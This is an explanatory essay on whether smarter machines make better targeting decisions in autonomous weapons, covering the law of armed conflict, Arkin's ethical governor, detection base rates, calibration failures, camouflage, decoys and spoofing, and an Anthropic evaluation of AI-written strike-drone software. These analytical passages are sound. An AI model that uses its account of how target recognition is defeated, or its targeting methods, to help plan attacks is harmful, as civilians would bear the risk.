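# Does greater machine intelligence improve decisions in autonomous military systems?

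## What do autonomous military systems decide, and what makes a decision better?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate modern artificial intelligence. By the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Newer software also recognises images, predicts movements and drafts plans, and armies are using it in weapons and in the staff work that comes before a strike.

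People disagree about whether this growing ability will spare civilians. The US government said in a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, wrote in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking that law. Who is right depends on what these systems decide and what people mean by a better decision.

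### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a brigade is hunting ammunition trucks on a road that runs past a village. A camera on a drone finds a warm, moving object. Identifying it means judging both whether it is a truck and whether that truck is currently serving an army, two judgements that people easily confuse. The next step is to predict where the truck will be when the munition arrives, who will be near it and what its cargo will do when it burns. A person or a program chooses which truck to strike, with which munition and when, and the attack either goes ahead or does not. If it does, an analyst later examines the wreck to work out what the strike hit. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

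With a guided munition, people make nearly all of the decisions. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself, but towards a target that a person has already identified. The Pentagon therefore classes it as semi-autonomous, meaning that it engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The original version of the Pentagon's policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), barred a semi-autonomous armed drone from picking a new target by itself if its radio link failed.

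A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. It can take over much of the finding, identifying and predicting. Outlook India (2026) reports that Israel describes its data-processing tools as decision support, with analysts identifying the targets, officers approving them and commanders deciding whether to strike. The Pentagon also says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV.

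| Step | Guided munition | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Person | Software, with a person | Weapon, inside an area people set |
| Identify | Person | Software proposes, person confirms | Weapon, by matching sensor readings to a target profile |
| Predict effects | Person | Software may estimate, person judges | Mostly people, before activation |
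| Choose | Person | Software ranks, person chooses | Weapon |
| Attack or hold back | Person launches, munition homes in | Person | Weapon |
| Assess | Person | Software may help | Mostly people, afterwards |

The row on predicting effects is the difficult one, because whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, according to an Anews report on the diplomatic talks about these weapons (states agreed in November 2026 to continue the talks for two more years). People therefore have to judge the effects of a whole class of possible attacks in advance, and the weapon that later encounters a particular truck may have no estimate of who is standing beside it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who conduct those talks, would address this by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number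 of attacks. These limits keep the advance judgement manageable, but they do not move it to the moment of the strike.

Real systems do not always fit into one column. The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on the choice to let a machine act. But on 4 September 2026, the chair of the international talks said that the working definition the states were about to adopt depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On those two readings, the same drone could count as semi-autonomous in the United States and autonomous under the definition from the Geneva talks.

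Target groups raise a similar problem. The chair counted a target group as a human selection if military personnel had identified a particular formation, but not if the system picks targets itself from a category of objects. If a drone swarm is sent after one formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before it arrives, it is unclear, as Just Security notes, whether searching for the individual tanks still falls under the original human choice. The American wording may still change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

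People and software can each handle small parts of the same strike decision. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage say operators directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed this account. If it is right, the software made only a small part of the decision and may have made it well, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have protected the people at the station.

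### What the law requires of an attacker

Three of an attacker's duties under the law of armed conflict matter here. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objects. In a war between states, a civilian is, roughly, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, apart from inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. *Civilian person*, an entry in the ICRC's legal casebook, adds that a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. The treaty source is Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Not every state has joined the protocol, as Turkey's delegate pointed out at the September session.

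Distinction also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering, so recognising a soldier is not enough to establish that he may be shot. For objects, the ICRC separates things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, from things that become military through their use, purpose or location. Recognising a tank is almost always enough to identify it as a military object. But a civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and be back on its ordinary route before a missile lands, so even perfectly accurate recognition of buses would not establish whether that bus is a military object.

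The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A truck may be a lawful target and still be off limits while it is parked outside a school. Because the rule concerns expected harm and anticipated advantage, the quality of the forecast matters legally. But the rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and a better forecast does not settle that question.

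The duty to take precautions requires an army to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, such as taking another look, waiting until a truck has passed a village, or using a smaller munition. What is feasible depends on the army's equipment, so an army with better sensors arguably must check more than one without them.

### The simplest rule for when to attack

Decision theory has an elementary way to turn uncertainty about a target into a choice. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *B* the benefit of a correct attack and *H* the harm of a wrong one, with both measured on the same scale. Count holding back as zero. The expected value of attacking is then

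*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

and this is above zero only when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a wrong attack is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nineteen times as bad (*H* = 19*B*), the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

The formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and *B* is the easiest to inflate. Holding back counts as zero, so *B* has to include whatever the enemy would do with a truck that got through. A commander who believes the truck's shells will fall on his own troops tonight may set *B* five times higher. With the same *H*, his threshold drops from 95% to about 79% without any new information about the truck.

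Unlike the formula, the rule of distinction does not weigh *B* against *H*. Article 50 requires that a person of doubtful status be treated as a civilian, however valuable the attack would be. It sets no threshold for doubt, so the 95% figure is an illustration, not a legal standard. The formula also leaves out bystanders killed when the target was correctly identified, which is the harm that proportionality covers. It offers only two options, while the duty of precaution often requires a third, which is to find out more. Philosophers have deeper objections to expected-value rules, but the formula still shows exactly where a machine's estimate enters the decision and what happens when the estimate is wrong.

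### Five things "better" can mean

The most familiar sense of "better" is accuracy, the share of a system's judgements that are correct. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. The threshold rule shows why the distinction between accuracy and calibration matters.

Two hypothetical recognisers, X and Y, each label 100 vehicles as enemy trucks. X is right about 92 of them and gives every one 99% confidence. Y is right about only 87, but it gives 98% confidence to 50 vehicles, of which 49 are enemy trucks, and 76% to the other 50, of which 38 are. With a 95% threshold for attack and *H* = 19*B*, X's output leads to 100 attacks, eight of them wrong, for a total of 92 − (8 × 19), or −60 in units of *B*. Y's output leads to 50 attacks, one of them wrong, for a total of 49 − 19, or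 +30. Y is less accurate but produces a much better result. Anyone who had checked X's real success rate would have attacked none of the vehicles it labelled, because 92% is below the threshold.

Reliability in new conditions is separate from accuracy and calibration. The figures for X and Y were measured on a particular set of vehicles, in a particular season and light, against an enemy who behaved in a particular way. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use, can worsen both accuracy and calibration, and an enemy has good reason to cause it. US policy therefore calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who take countermeasures, and the ICRC wants testing in realistic and variable environments.

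Autonomous weapons are much easier to make reliable when their task is narrow. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), Kate Conroy, a researcher on military autonomy, argues that they can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. Her example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. By contrast, she argues, systems that extrapolate from patchy data about who is a lawful target can be very unreliable. A more general system might therefore recognise far more kinds of object than the ship's gun and still be less reliable.

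None of this determines whether an attack is lawful. An attacker who identifies the truck correctly and destroys it in a crowded market may have broken the rule of proportionality. Hitting the wrong truck may not break the law if the attacker took every feasible precaution.

A lawful decision is not always morally right. Conroy observes that lawful uses of weapons can still horrify the people who live through their effects. She also argues that people planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars in detail, using software that followed their instructions exactly. If she is right, a more accurate and reliable system would have carried out the same plans more efficiently.

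### Four parts of intelligence

"Greater intelligence" is as vague a phrase as "better decision". For military systems it covers at least four abilities, and a machine can be strong in one and weak in another.

Sensing is the ability to detect and recognise what is physically there. A typical autonomous weapon registers heat, movement, shape or speed and compares the readings with a stored target profile. Better sensing most directly helps the system find the truck and identify what it physically is.

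A world model is a system's internal representation of how things stand and how they would change if it acted. The system uses it to estimate where the truck will be in four minutes, when the camera's picture will be out of date, and what blast, fire and falling walls would do. Predicting effects depends on this model, as does any forecast used to judge proportionality.

A model of people represents what they want, believe and are about to do. Without one, a system can judge only by outward appearance when a driver climbs down with his hands up, or when villagers run towards a burning truck because someone they know is inside. Much in the law depends on what people are doing and why, including whether they are surrendering or directly participating in hostilities.

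The last ability is optimisation, which means searching possible plans for those that score well on an objective. If the objective is to stop as many trucks as possible by nightfall, a strong planner will find combinations of routes, timings and munitions that a tired staff officer would miss. This search doesn't add to the system's information about the road or the village. It relies on the estimates the other abilities supply and the objective it is given, so if that objective leaves out the villagers, a more powerful search will not favour plans that spare them.

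## Why might a machine fight more ethically than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gives the best-known answer. He hypothesizes that intelligent robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than people currently can, and he develops the idea at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He doesn't expect the robots to be perfect. If they broke the law of armed conflict less often than soldiers do in comparable circumstances, fewer civilians would die, and he thinks that is reason enough to pursue the research.

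### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin's first argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may die if he waits to find out whether the driver is a bomber. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. Under the threshold rule, the soldier's survival adds to *B*, the benefit of a correct attack, and so lowers the certainty he needs before firing. Replacing him with a robot raises the required certainty again. The gain largely disappears if the robot is guarding other soldiers, because their lives then count towards *B*.

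Arkin also argues that engineers can build robots without the fear, anger and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgement. He adds that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the view that this tendency contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

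His other three reasons concern what robots could do. Robots could carry better sensors, including radar that sees through walls. Before firing, they could combine information from more sources than a person can handle. And a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, which might make violations rarer.

About half of Arkin's argument is that machines lack emotions such as fear and anger, which has little to do with intelligence, since a landmine lacks them too. Lacking these emotions helps only if a weapon can already tell whom it may attack, so this advantage depends on the sensing and judgement that Arkin treats as separate benefits.

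Emotion can also hold soldiers back. Arkin himself cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that, of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War, 80% had the opportunity to fire at enemy positions during an engagement but only 15% did. Historians have doubted Marshall's figures. But if a reluctance to kill restrains many people, a machine without emotions lacks that restraint, and its designers have to replace it.

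### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin relies heavily on the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team survey (MHAT IV) for evidence of how soldiers behave. The US Army team gathered its data in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006, using anonymous questionnaires and group discussions. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). It also asked about ethics for the first time, at the request of commanders in Iraq.

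About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report it. Arkin also notes that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, while 17% of the troops would have treated them all as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information.

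These figures are uncertain because published accounts of them differ. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the 2006 results for soldiers alone: 13% had damaged property unnecessarily and 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant. The 13% is already above the 10% announced for both kinds of mistreatment, and the marines would have had to report almost none to bring the average down to 10%. The accounts also differ on whether soldiers would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. In Arkin's list, 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would, but in Warner and colleagues' table, 44% agreed and 56% did not.

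The design had weaknesses too. The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), a report on the next survey, in 2007, acknowledges that nobody had validated the ethics questions. Local medical staff and unit leaders chose the participants, mostly from combat companies, so the results do not represent all the troops in Iraq. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who held troubling views had not acted on them, although that is hard to reconcile with the mistreatment some troops reported.

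The survey barely covered targeting, which is the larger problem for Arkin's purpose. A weapon that selects and attacks targets does not take over the handling of detainees, so it would not stop a soldier from kicking one. The survey did not measure how often troops shot someone they had no right to shoot. The closest questions were about the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Among soldiers, 11% said members of their unit "modified" the rules to accomplish the mission, and 6% said members ignored them.

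Survey evidence gives some support to the idea that combat itself makes people behave worse. Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade in 2008 and scored their exposure to combat on a scale from 0 to 45. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point was associated with about 7% higher odds of mistreating noncombatants. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the rest, which corresponds to roughly double the odds. The odds estimate rests on only 28 soldiers who admitted mistreatment. Post-traumatic stress no longer predicted mistreatment once the researchers took combat exposure into account. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a reply to Congress, likewise said nobody had established that mental health problems cause ethical violations.

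The brigade had also gone through a new ethics course, in which leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing film clips with their own soldiers. The clips included scenes of troops searching a village and deciding whether a child was a combatant. Before the course, 13.6% of a sample of 397 soldiers reported damaging property unnecessarily. About three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample did. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 41.6% to 64.4%.

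Warner and colleagues could not randomise the training or follow individual soldiers, and some soldiers may just have learned which answers their leaders wanted. But the second group had seen more combat on several measures, which should have made its conduct worse. If even part of the improvement was real, an inexpensive course raised the standard of human conduct that a robot would have to beat.

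### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a program to replace the soldier's restraint and called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out, and it can block any lethal action. Suppose a drone has found the ammunition trucks from the earlier example and its control software proposes a strike.

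The governor receives the proposed strike, the drone's sensor readings, a set of written rules and any outside intelligence. It turns these into simple statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is near a hospital". Each judgement about a target has a degree of certainty, and people set the minimum before the mission. If the certainty about the trucks is below that minimum, the drone is not allowed to attack them, though it can try to get a better look.

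The governor then checks the statements against the rules. Some rules are prohibitions, drawn from the law of war or the mission's orders, and the governor stops any attack that would breach one. Others are obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and at least one must require the attack. If striking the trucks would breach no prohibition but no order requires it, the drone holds fire and continues its mission.

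If an attack passes both checks, a part of the program estimates its collateral damage. It compares the available weapons and release positions, rejects any that would breach a prohibition and looks for the option that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings. It then compares that harm with a limit based on the target's military importance, graded from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a grade 1 target justified no collateral damage, grade 2 a low level, grades 3 and 4 a medium level and grade 5 a high level. The designers invented these limits for the demonstration. If no option falls within the limit, the governor blocks the attack and reports why.

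Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the prototype in a computer simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the strike because its rules protected cultural landmarks and classified the cemetery as one. That rule would not have applied if the same soldiers had gathered in an open field, where any civilian mourners would have counted only as expected collateral damage.

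In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor searched until it found a release position that spared the hospital and the flats. It then allowed the attack, even though people in the taxi might die, because the expected harm was within the limit for that target.

In both scenarios the program was given facts that a real weapon would have to establish for itself. The designers openly assumed that accurate identification was achievable, and they did not test soldiers on the same scenarios. The simulation showed that a program can apply a short list of rules to a known situation, but it could not show that the program would behave better than a person in a real one.

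### What later defenders added

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) summarizes a longer paper by the philosopher Erich Riesen. He argues that remotely piloted drones protect their operators from being killed but still expose them to the psychological and moral harm of killing, which autonomous weapons could spare them. He also argues that such weapons could make non-lethal warfare possible, reducing deaths among enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

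Riesen's argument applies to weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, so it gives a reason to want them but doesn't show that anyone can build them. The first part of the argument also concerns harm to the attacker's own side. Sparing operators distress doesn't protect civilians, and may put them at greater risk if that distress used to make operators hesitate.

Steven Umbrello and two co-authors argued in 2020 that weapons should eventually replace people in war because they behave more consistently, but only if the weapons are constrained by an ethical code. This consistency is valuable when the code is right, but an error in the code can cause every weapon running it to make the same mistake.

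### Can a machine tell who is a civilian?

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objects that machines lack the abilities Arkin's case depends on. Their sensors cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, especially when the fighters wear no uniform. No one has written a definition of a civilian that a computer can apply, and the legal definition is little help because it describes civilians largely as people who are not combatants. Recognising a civilian often takes common sense about what people are doing and why.

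Arkin largely concedes the point about existing machines, listing better discrimination between combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. He replies that sensors and software will improve, and that in the meantime a robot can hold fire whenever its confidence is low. Greater intelligence could resolve this part of Sharkey's objection, and tests can measure the progress. Arkin's reply assumes that the robot's confidence is well calibrated, so that it is low when the robot is likely to be wrong.

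Sharkey's point about proportionality is harder to answer with better technology. He separates the easy problem of choosing a weapon that limits collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether the military gain justifies an attack at all. The governor addresses the easy problem by searching for a suitable weapon and release position. It takes its answer to the hard problem from a table of five grades that people wrote in advance, and a better forecast of who would die in the taxi would not show whether that answer is right.

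### Must a person make the decision?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that the law of armed conflict requires human judgement, much as a fair trial requires a human judge. On this view, someone who may be about to die is entitled to have a person consider whether killing them is justified, even if a machine would rarely make the wrong decision.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people do exercise judgement when they write the rules, set the limits and decide to launch. They can also question whether requiring more human judgement protects the people at risk. If a human crew would wrongly kill ten villagers in a year and a machine would wrongly kill four, most villagers would presumably prefer the machine. Asaro's argument is strongest when the rules failed to anticipate a situation, because then no one has considered the case. The disagreement is partly about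 what people owe to those they might kill, so a more accurate machine would not end it.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its opponents have admitted, at least in some settings. But he sees a difficulty, because just war theory commonly holds that even an enemy is owed some respect as a person. A robot cannot recognise anyone as a person, so letting it decide to kill may fail to show that respect.

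One reply is that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone either. If a gunner can respect a target he never sees, perhaps a commander who sends an autonomous weapon can respect its targets too. Sparrow accepts that the philosophical foundations of the case against these weapons are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still thinks they are strong enough to support a ban. Better recognition of faces or gestures would not meet his objection. A machine that understood people as persons might, but it would be very different from a governor that checks a list.

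Ross Bellaby, who writes on the ethics of security, argues that a weapon bound by its code is not a full ethical agent, even if machine learning makes it look as though it decides for itself. That appearance may tempt operators to think they are no longer responsible, though they remain responsible for decisions they cannot control.

Arkin can accept much of this. In a later essay, he says he does not use "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense, which involves free will. His robots have to comply with rules, which they can do without being moral agents. But the governor can refuse only what its rules prohibit, while a soldier can refuse an order that no written rule anticipated. This makes the governor a poor safeguard against the deliberately planned harms that Conroy describes.

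More intelligence might even make Bellaby's problem worse. A machine that can think critically about its rules could refuse to commit an atrocity, but it could also reject a rule that protects civilians. Bellaby concludes that such a weapon would be unpredictable and dangerous.

### Can anyone prove that a machine will behave?

In 2014, Matthias Englert and two co-authors raised a mathematical difficulty based on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof assumes that such a program, a checker, exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

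Englert and his co-authors turn this into a moral dilemma. They construct an artificial situation in which one of a robot's two choices is clearly better, but working out which one requires solving Turing's problem. No algorithm can make the right choice in every version of the situation, so neither faster hardware nor a cleverer program would remove this limit.

The result is sound, but it weakens Arkin's proposal less than it might seem to. Although it rules out a method that works for *every* program, engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, especially one with a short list of rules and a fixed time limit. They can also program a weapon to hold fire whenever a check does not finish. Nothing suggests that soldiers could solve the artificial dilemma either.

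A proof about the governor would cover only part of the weapon. It might establish that the drone never strikes a target labelled as near a hospital, but not that the software reading the camera image recognises hospitals. Broader abilities usually make that software harder to verify, so greater intelligence can reduce errors while making it harder to prove how many remain.

### Better than which humans?

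Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, but his evidence comes from several different groups. The troops in MHAT IV were mostly from combat units in a long counterinsurgency. Among them, anger and heavy combat were associated with worse conduct. Soldiers surveyed after the ethics course reported better conduct than soldiers from the same brigade surveyed before it. A robot might behave better than the average soldier of 2006 and still behave worse than a trained soldier under a good sergeant.

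The crew of a remotely piloted drone is a more demanding comparison for an autonomous weapon than a soldier on the battlefield. The crew are in no physical danger from the people they are watching, so they already have much of the advantage that Arkin lists first. They can also use the same sensors and outside intelligence as an autonomous weapon. Arkin points out that remote crews have still been involved in abuses, and he worries that distance numbs people to killing. This is a good reason not to assume that remote crews behave well, but it also shows that removing fear for one's own life does not by itself produce good conduct.

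Because the governor works as a veto, an army could also attach it to a weapon that a person controls, so that an attack required both the person's decision and the program's approval. A frightened or vengeful operator would then face many of the same prohibitions as Arkin's robot, and could still decide not to attack when the rules did not include a reason to hold back. A program that wrongly blocked attacks would also do harm, particularly to troops under fire.

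A fair test of Arkin's hypothesis would therefore give a trained crew and an autonomous system the same sensors, time and rules, with and without a veto. It would count both wrongful attacks and missed lawful ones. It should also include situations the rule-writers did not foresee, since those are where human judgement is supposed to help.

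## Does better sensing make target identification reliable?

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 10 of them are hostile. A detector flags 95% of the hostile vehicles and 5% of the others. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile vehicles and 49.5 innocent ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are right. An operator who knew only that the detector was "95% accurate" might expect 95% of its alarms to be right.

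If π is the share of vehicles that are hostile, *s* the share of those that the detector finds and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the share of flagged vehicles that are hostile from 16% to about 66%. Finding every hostile vehicle while the false-alarm rate stays at 5% raises that share only to 17%. To reach the first section's illustrative threshold of 95%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one innocent vehicle flagged in every 2,000.

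The result also depends heavily on the base rate, π. If half the vehicles were hostile, the original detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time. So the same equipment can work well against an armoured column but misidentify most of the vehicles it flags in ordinary traffic.

The example assumes that a sensor can detect hostility. Drawing on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a Ukrainian kit that recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, among other things. These categories are based on appearance. As with the bus in the first section, correctly labelling a minivan does not establish whether it is a military object.

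### When a second sensor helps

An army can add a second sensor and act only when both agree. Suppose a thermal camera has the same error rates as the ordinary camera but makes its mistakes independently. Both cameras would flag about nine of the ten hostile vehicles and only two or three innocent ones, so about 78% of their joint alarms would be right. However, requiring agreement would miss nearly 10% of the hostile vehicles, compared with 5% for one camera.

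In practice, the two cameras' mistakes often have a common cause. If an army uses a civilian model of truck, a farmer's truck has the same outline and an equally warm engine, so both cameras will flag it. If the thermal camera repeats 80% of the ordinary camera's false alarms, about 40 innocent vehicles pass both checks and only about 19% of the joint alarms are correct. The second camera then adds very little, and may do harm if a commander treats the agreement as independent confirmation and believes the 78% figure.

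A second sensor is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes a test of printed patterns meant to hide uncrewed boats from camera software. The pattern hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of the 33 images where that detector had found the undisguised boat, and from a larger detector in 8 of 35. It never made the software label the boat as a harmless type. The pattern does not affect radar, so a radar track with no matching camera detection would raise a flag. The samples are small, and the researchers assumed that this radar check works. The flag would show only that an unidentified object is on the water, which is a reason to look again before deciding anything.

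### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Arkin's rule that a robot should hold fire whenever its confidence is low needs good calibration, but calibration alone is not enough. In the road example above, where 10 in 1,000 vehicles are hostile, a program that gave every vehicle a 1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell which ones were hostile.

Calibration can also get much worse when conditions change, even in models trained on relevant pictures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on civilian satellite and aerial pictures, both clear and degraded, for example with simulated cloud. Some of the models had trained on imagery of the Earth and others on everyday photographs. On two sets of clear pictures, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for both kinds of model.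 Under heavy cloud, both kinds were overconfident, and the gap rose to 25 points for the models trained on everyday photographs and 44 points for those trained on imagery of the Earth.

At the heaviest cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models remained so confident that a rule to abstain when unsure, such as Arkin's, would have let them answer almost every time. Standard methods of correcting confidence did not solve the problem. One roughly halved the confidence error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The models' ranking also changed, so performance on clear images would have been a poor guide for an army choosing a model to trust in bad weather. These were civilian tasks such as classifying land use, and a military system might do better or worse.

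Research on self-driving cars suggests the same. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), standard confidence corrections lost most of their benefit when the researchers degraded the sensor data, although corrections that adjusted for the input's unfamiliarity held up better. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on two earlier studies to argue that changed conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and that correcting confidence in fog does not restore accuracy. A weapon will not attack a vehicle it has not detected, but if it targets an ammunition truck and misses the bus behind it, it will underestimate the civilian harm.

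### Camouflage, decoys and false signals

An enemy can use camouflage when it will cause the most errors, whereas cloud occurs by chance. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University studied software trained to recognise 15 types of military vehicle from pictures without camouflage. They report that its performance fell substantially on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or a covering designed to defeat several kinds of sensor. Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible in these close-up, ground-level pictures, but the software had difficulty telling similar types apart. Since the types included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, it could confuse enemy and friendly vehicles.

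The researchers then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised scores on a standard detection scale of 0 to 100 by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The gain for the special covering was only 4.4 points, even after they had adapted the editing software with real examples. Preparation therefore helps most against camouflage that developers have anticipated and can imitate.

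Decoys cause the opposite error by leading a detector to report a weapon where there is only an inflatable copy. CSIS lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition in Ukraine, though it also reports that AI software can recognize some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. These findings may apply to different decoys. For example, a thermal camera can expose an inflatable tank because it has no warm engine, but a heater inside the decoy can imitate one.

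The worst deception for civilians is disguising military vehicles as civilian ones. If an army starts moving ammunition in bread vans, the share of bread vans that are hostile rises, and a well-designed detector should rate every bread van as more likely to be hostile. Better cameras cannot fix this when the military and civilian vans look identical from outside.

Enemies can also attack the signals a weapon uses to navigate. Jamming drowns out a satellite-navigation signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. This matters for identification because people often limit an autonomous weapon to a particular area, as the first section described. A weapon that miscalculates its position may search for targets outside that area while its own readings show it inside.

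### Anthropic's simulated tests

In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, a paper on tests in which general-purpose AI models wrote flight software for simulated drones. The tests covered several of Anthropic's Claude models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. After each simulated launch, the model received the results and revised its software before the next one. In the strike test, each model had five trials of twelve launches in each of nine settings, 540 launches in all.

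The easiest setting was a parked vehicle in bright colours. Opus 5's software hit it on 80% of launches and Sonnet 5's on 5%. When the vehicle drove at road speed, Opus 5's rate fell to 47% and Sonnet 5's to zero. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5's software hit it, on 8% of launches. No model consistently handled a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. Across all nine settings, the best model hit the target on 20% of launches.

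The drone did somewhat better against camouflage in another test, where it had to release an object over a target. A flight counted as a success if its typical drop landed within five metres of the target.

| Model | Hits on a parked, bright vehicle | Hits on a vehicle at road speed | Flights with drops within 5 m of a camouflaged, zig-zagging car | Typical (median) error in locating a photograph |
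| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 44% | 181 km |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 53% | 37 km |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 30% | 47 km |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | Almost none | 385 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | Almost none | 384 km |

Opus 5 led the strike test but came well behind both Mythos models at working out where a photograph was taken. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub in Cape Town, while Opus 5 got stuck on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand before choosing Melbourne. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead to better vision and knowledge of the world. But Mythos Preview placed fewer than a quarter of the photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, so this ability might narrow a search but would rarely locate a target.

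The navigation test shows that combining sensors can help drones handle some satellite signal faults but not others. When the signal dropped out near the destination, software from Opus 5 and the Mythos models detected that its instruments disagreed and stopped using the signal. Opus 5's drones typically finished 15 to 20 metres from the destination, and the Mythos models' drones slightly under 30. Drones running software from Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept following the bad signal and finished more than 100 metres away. When the false position drifted slowly, without a sudden jump to reveal it, all the models performed poorly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

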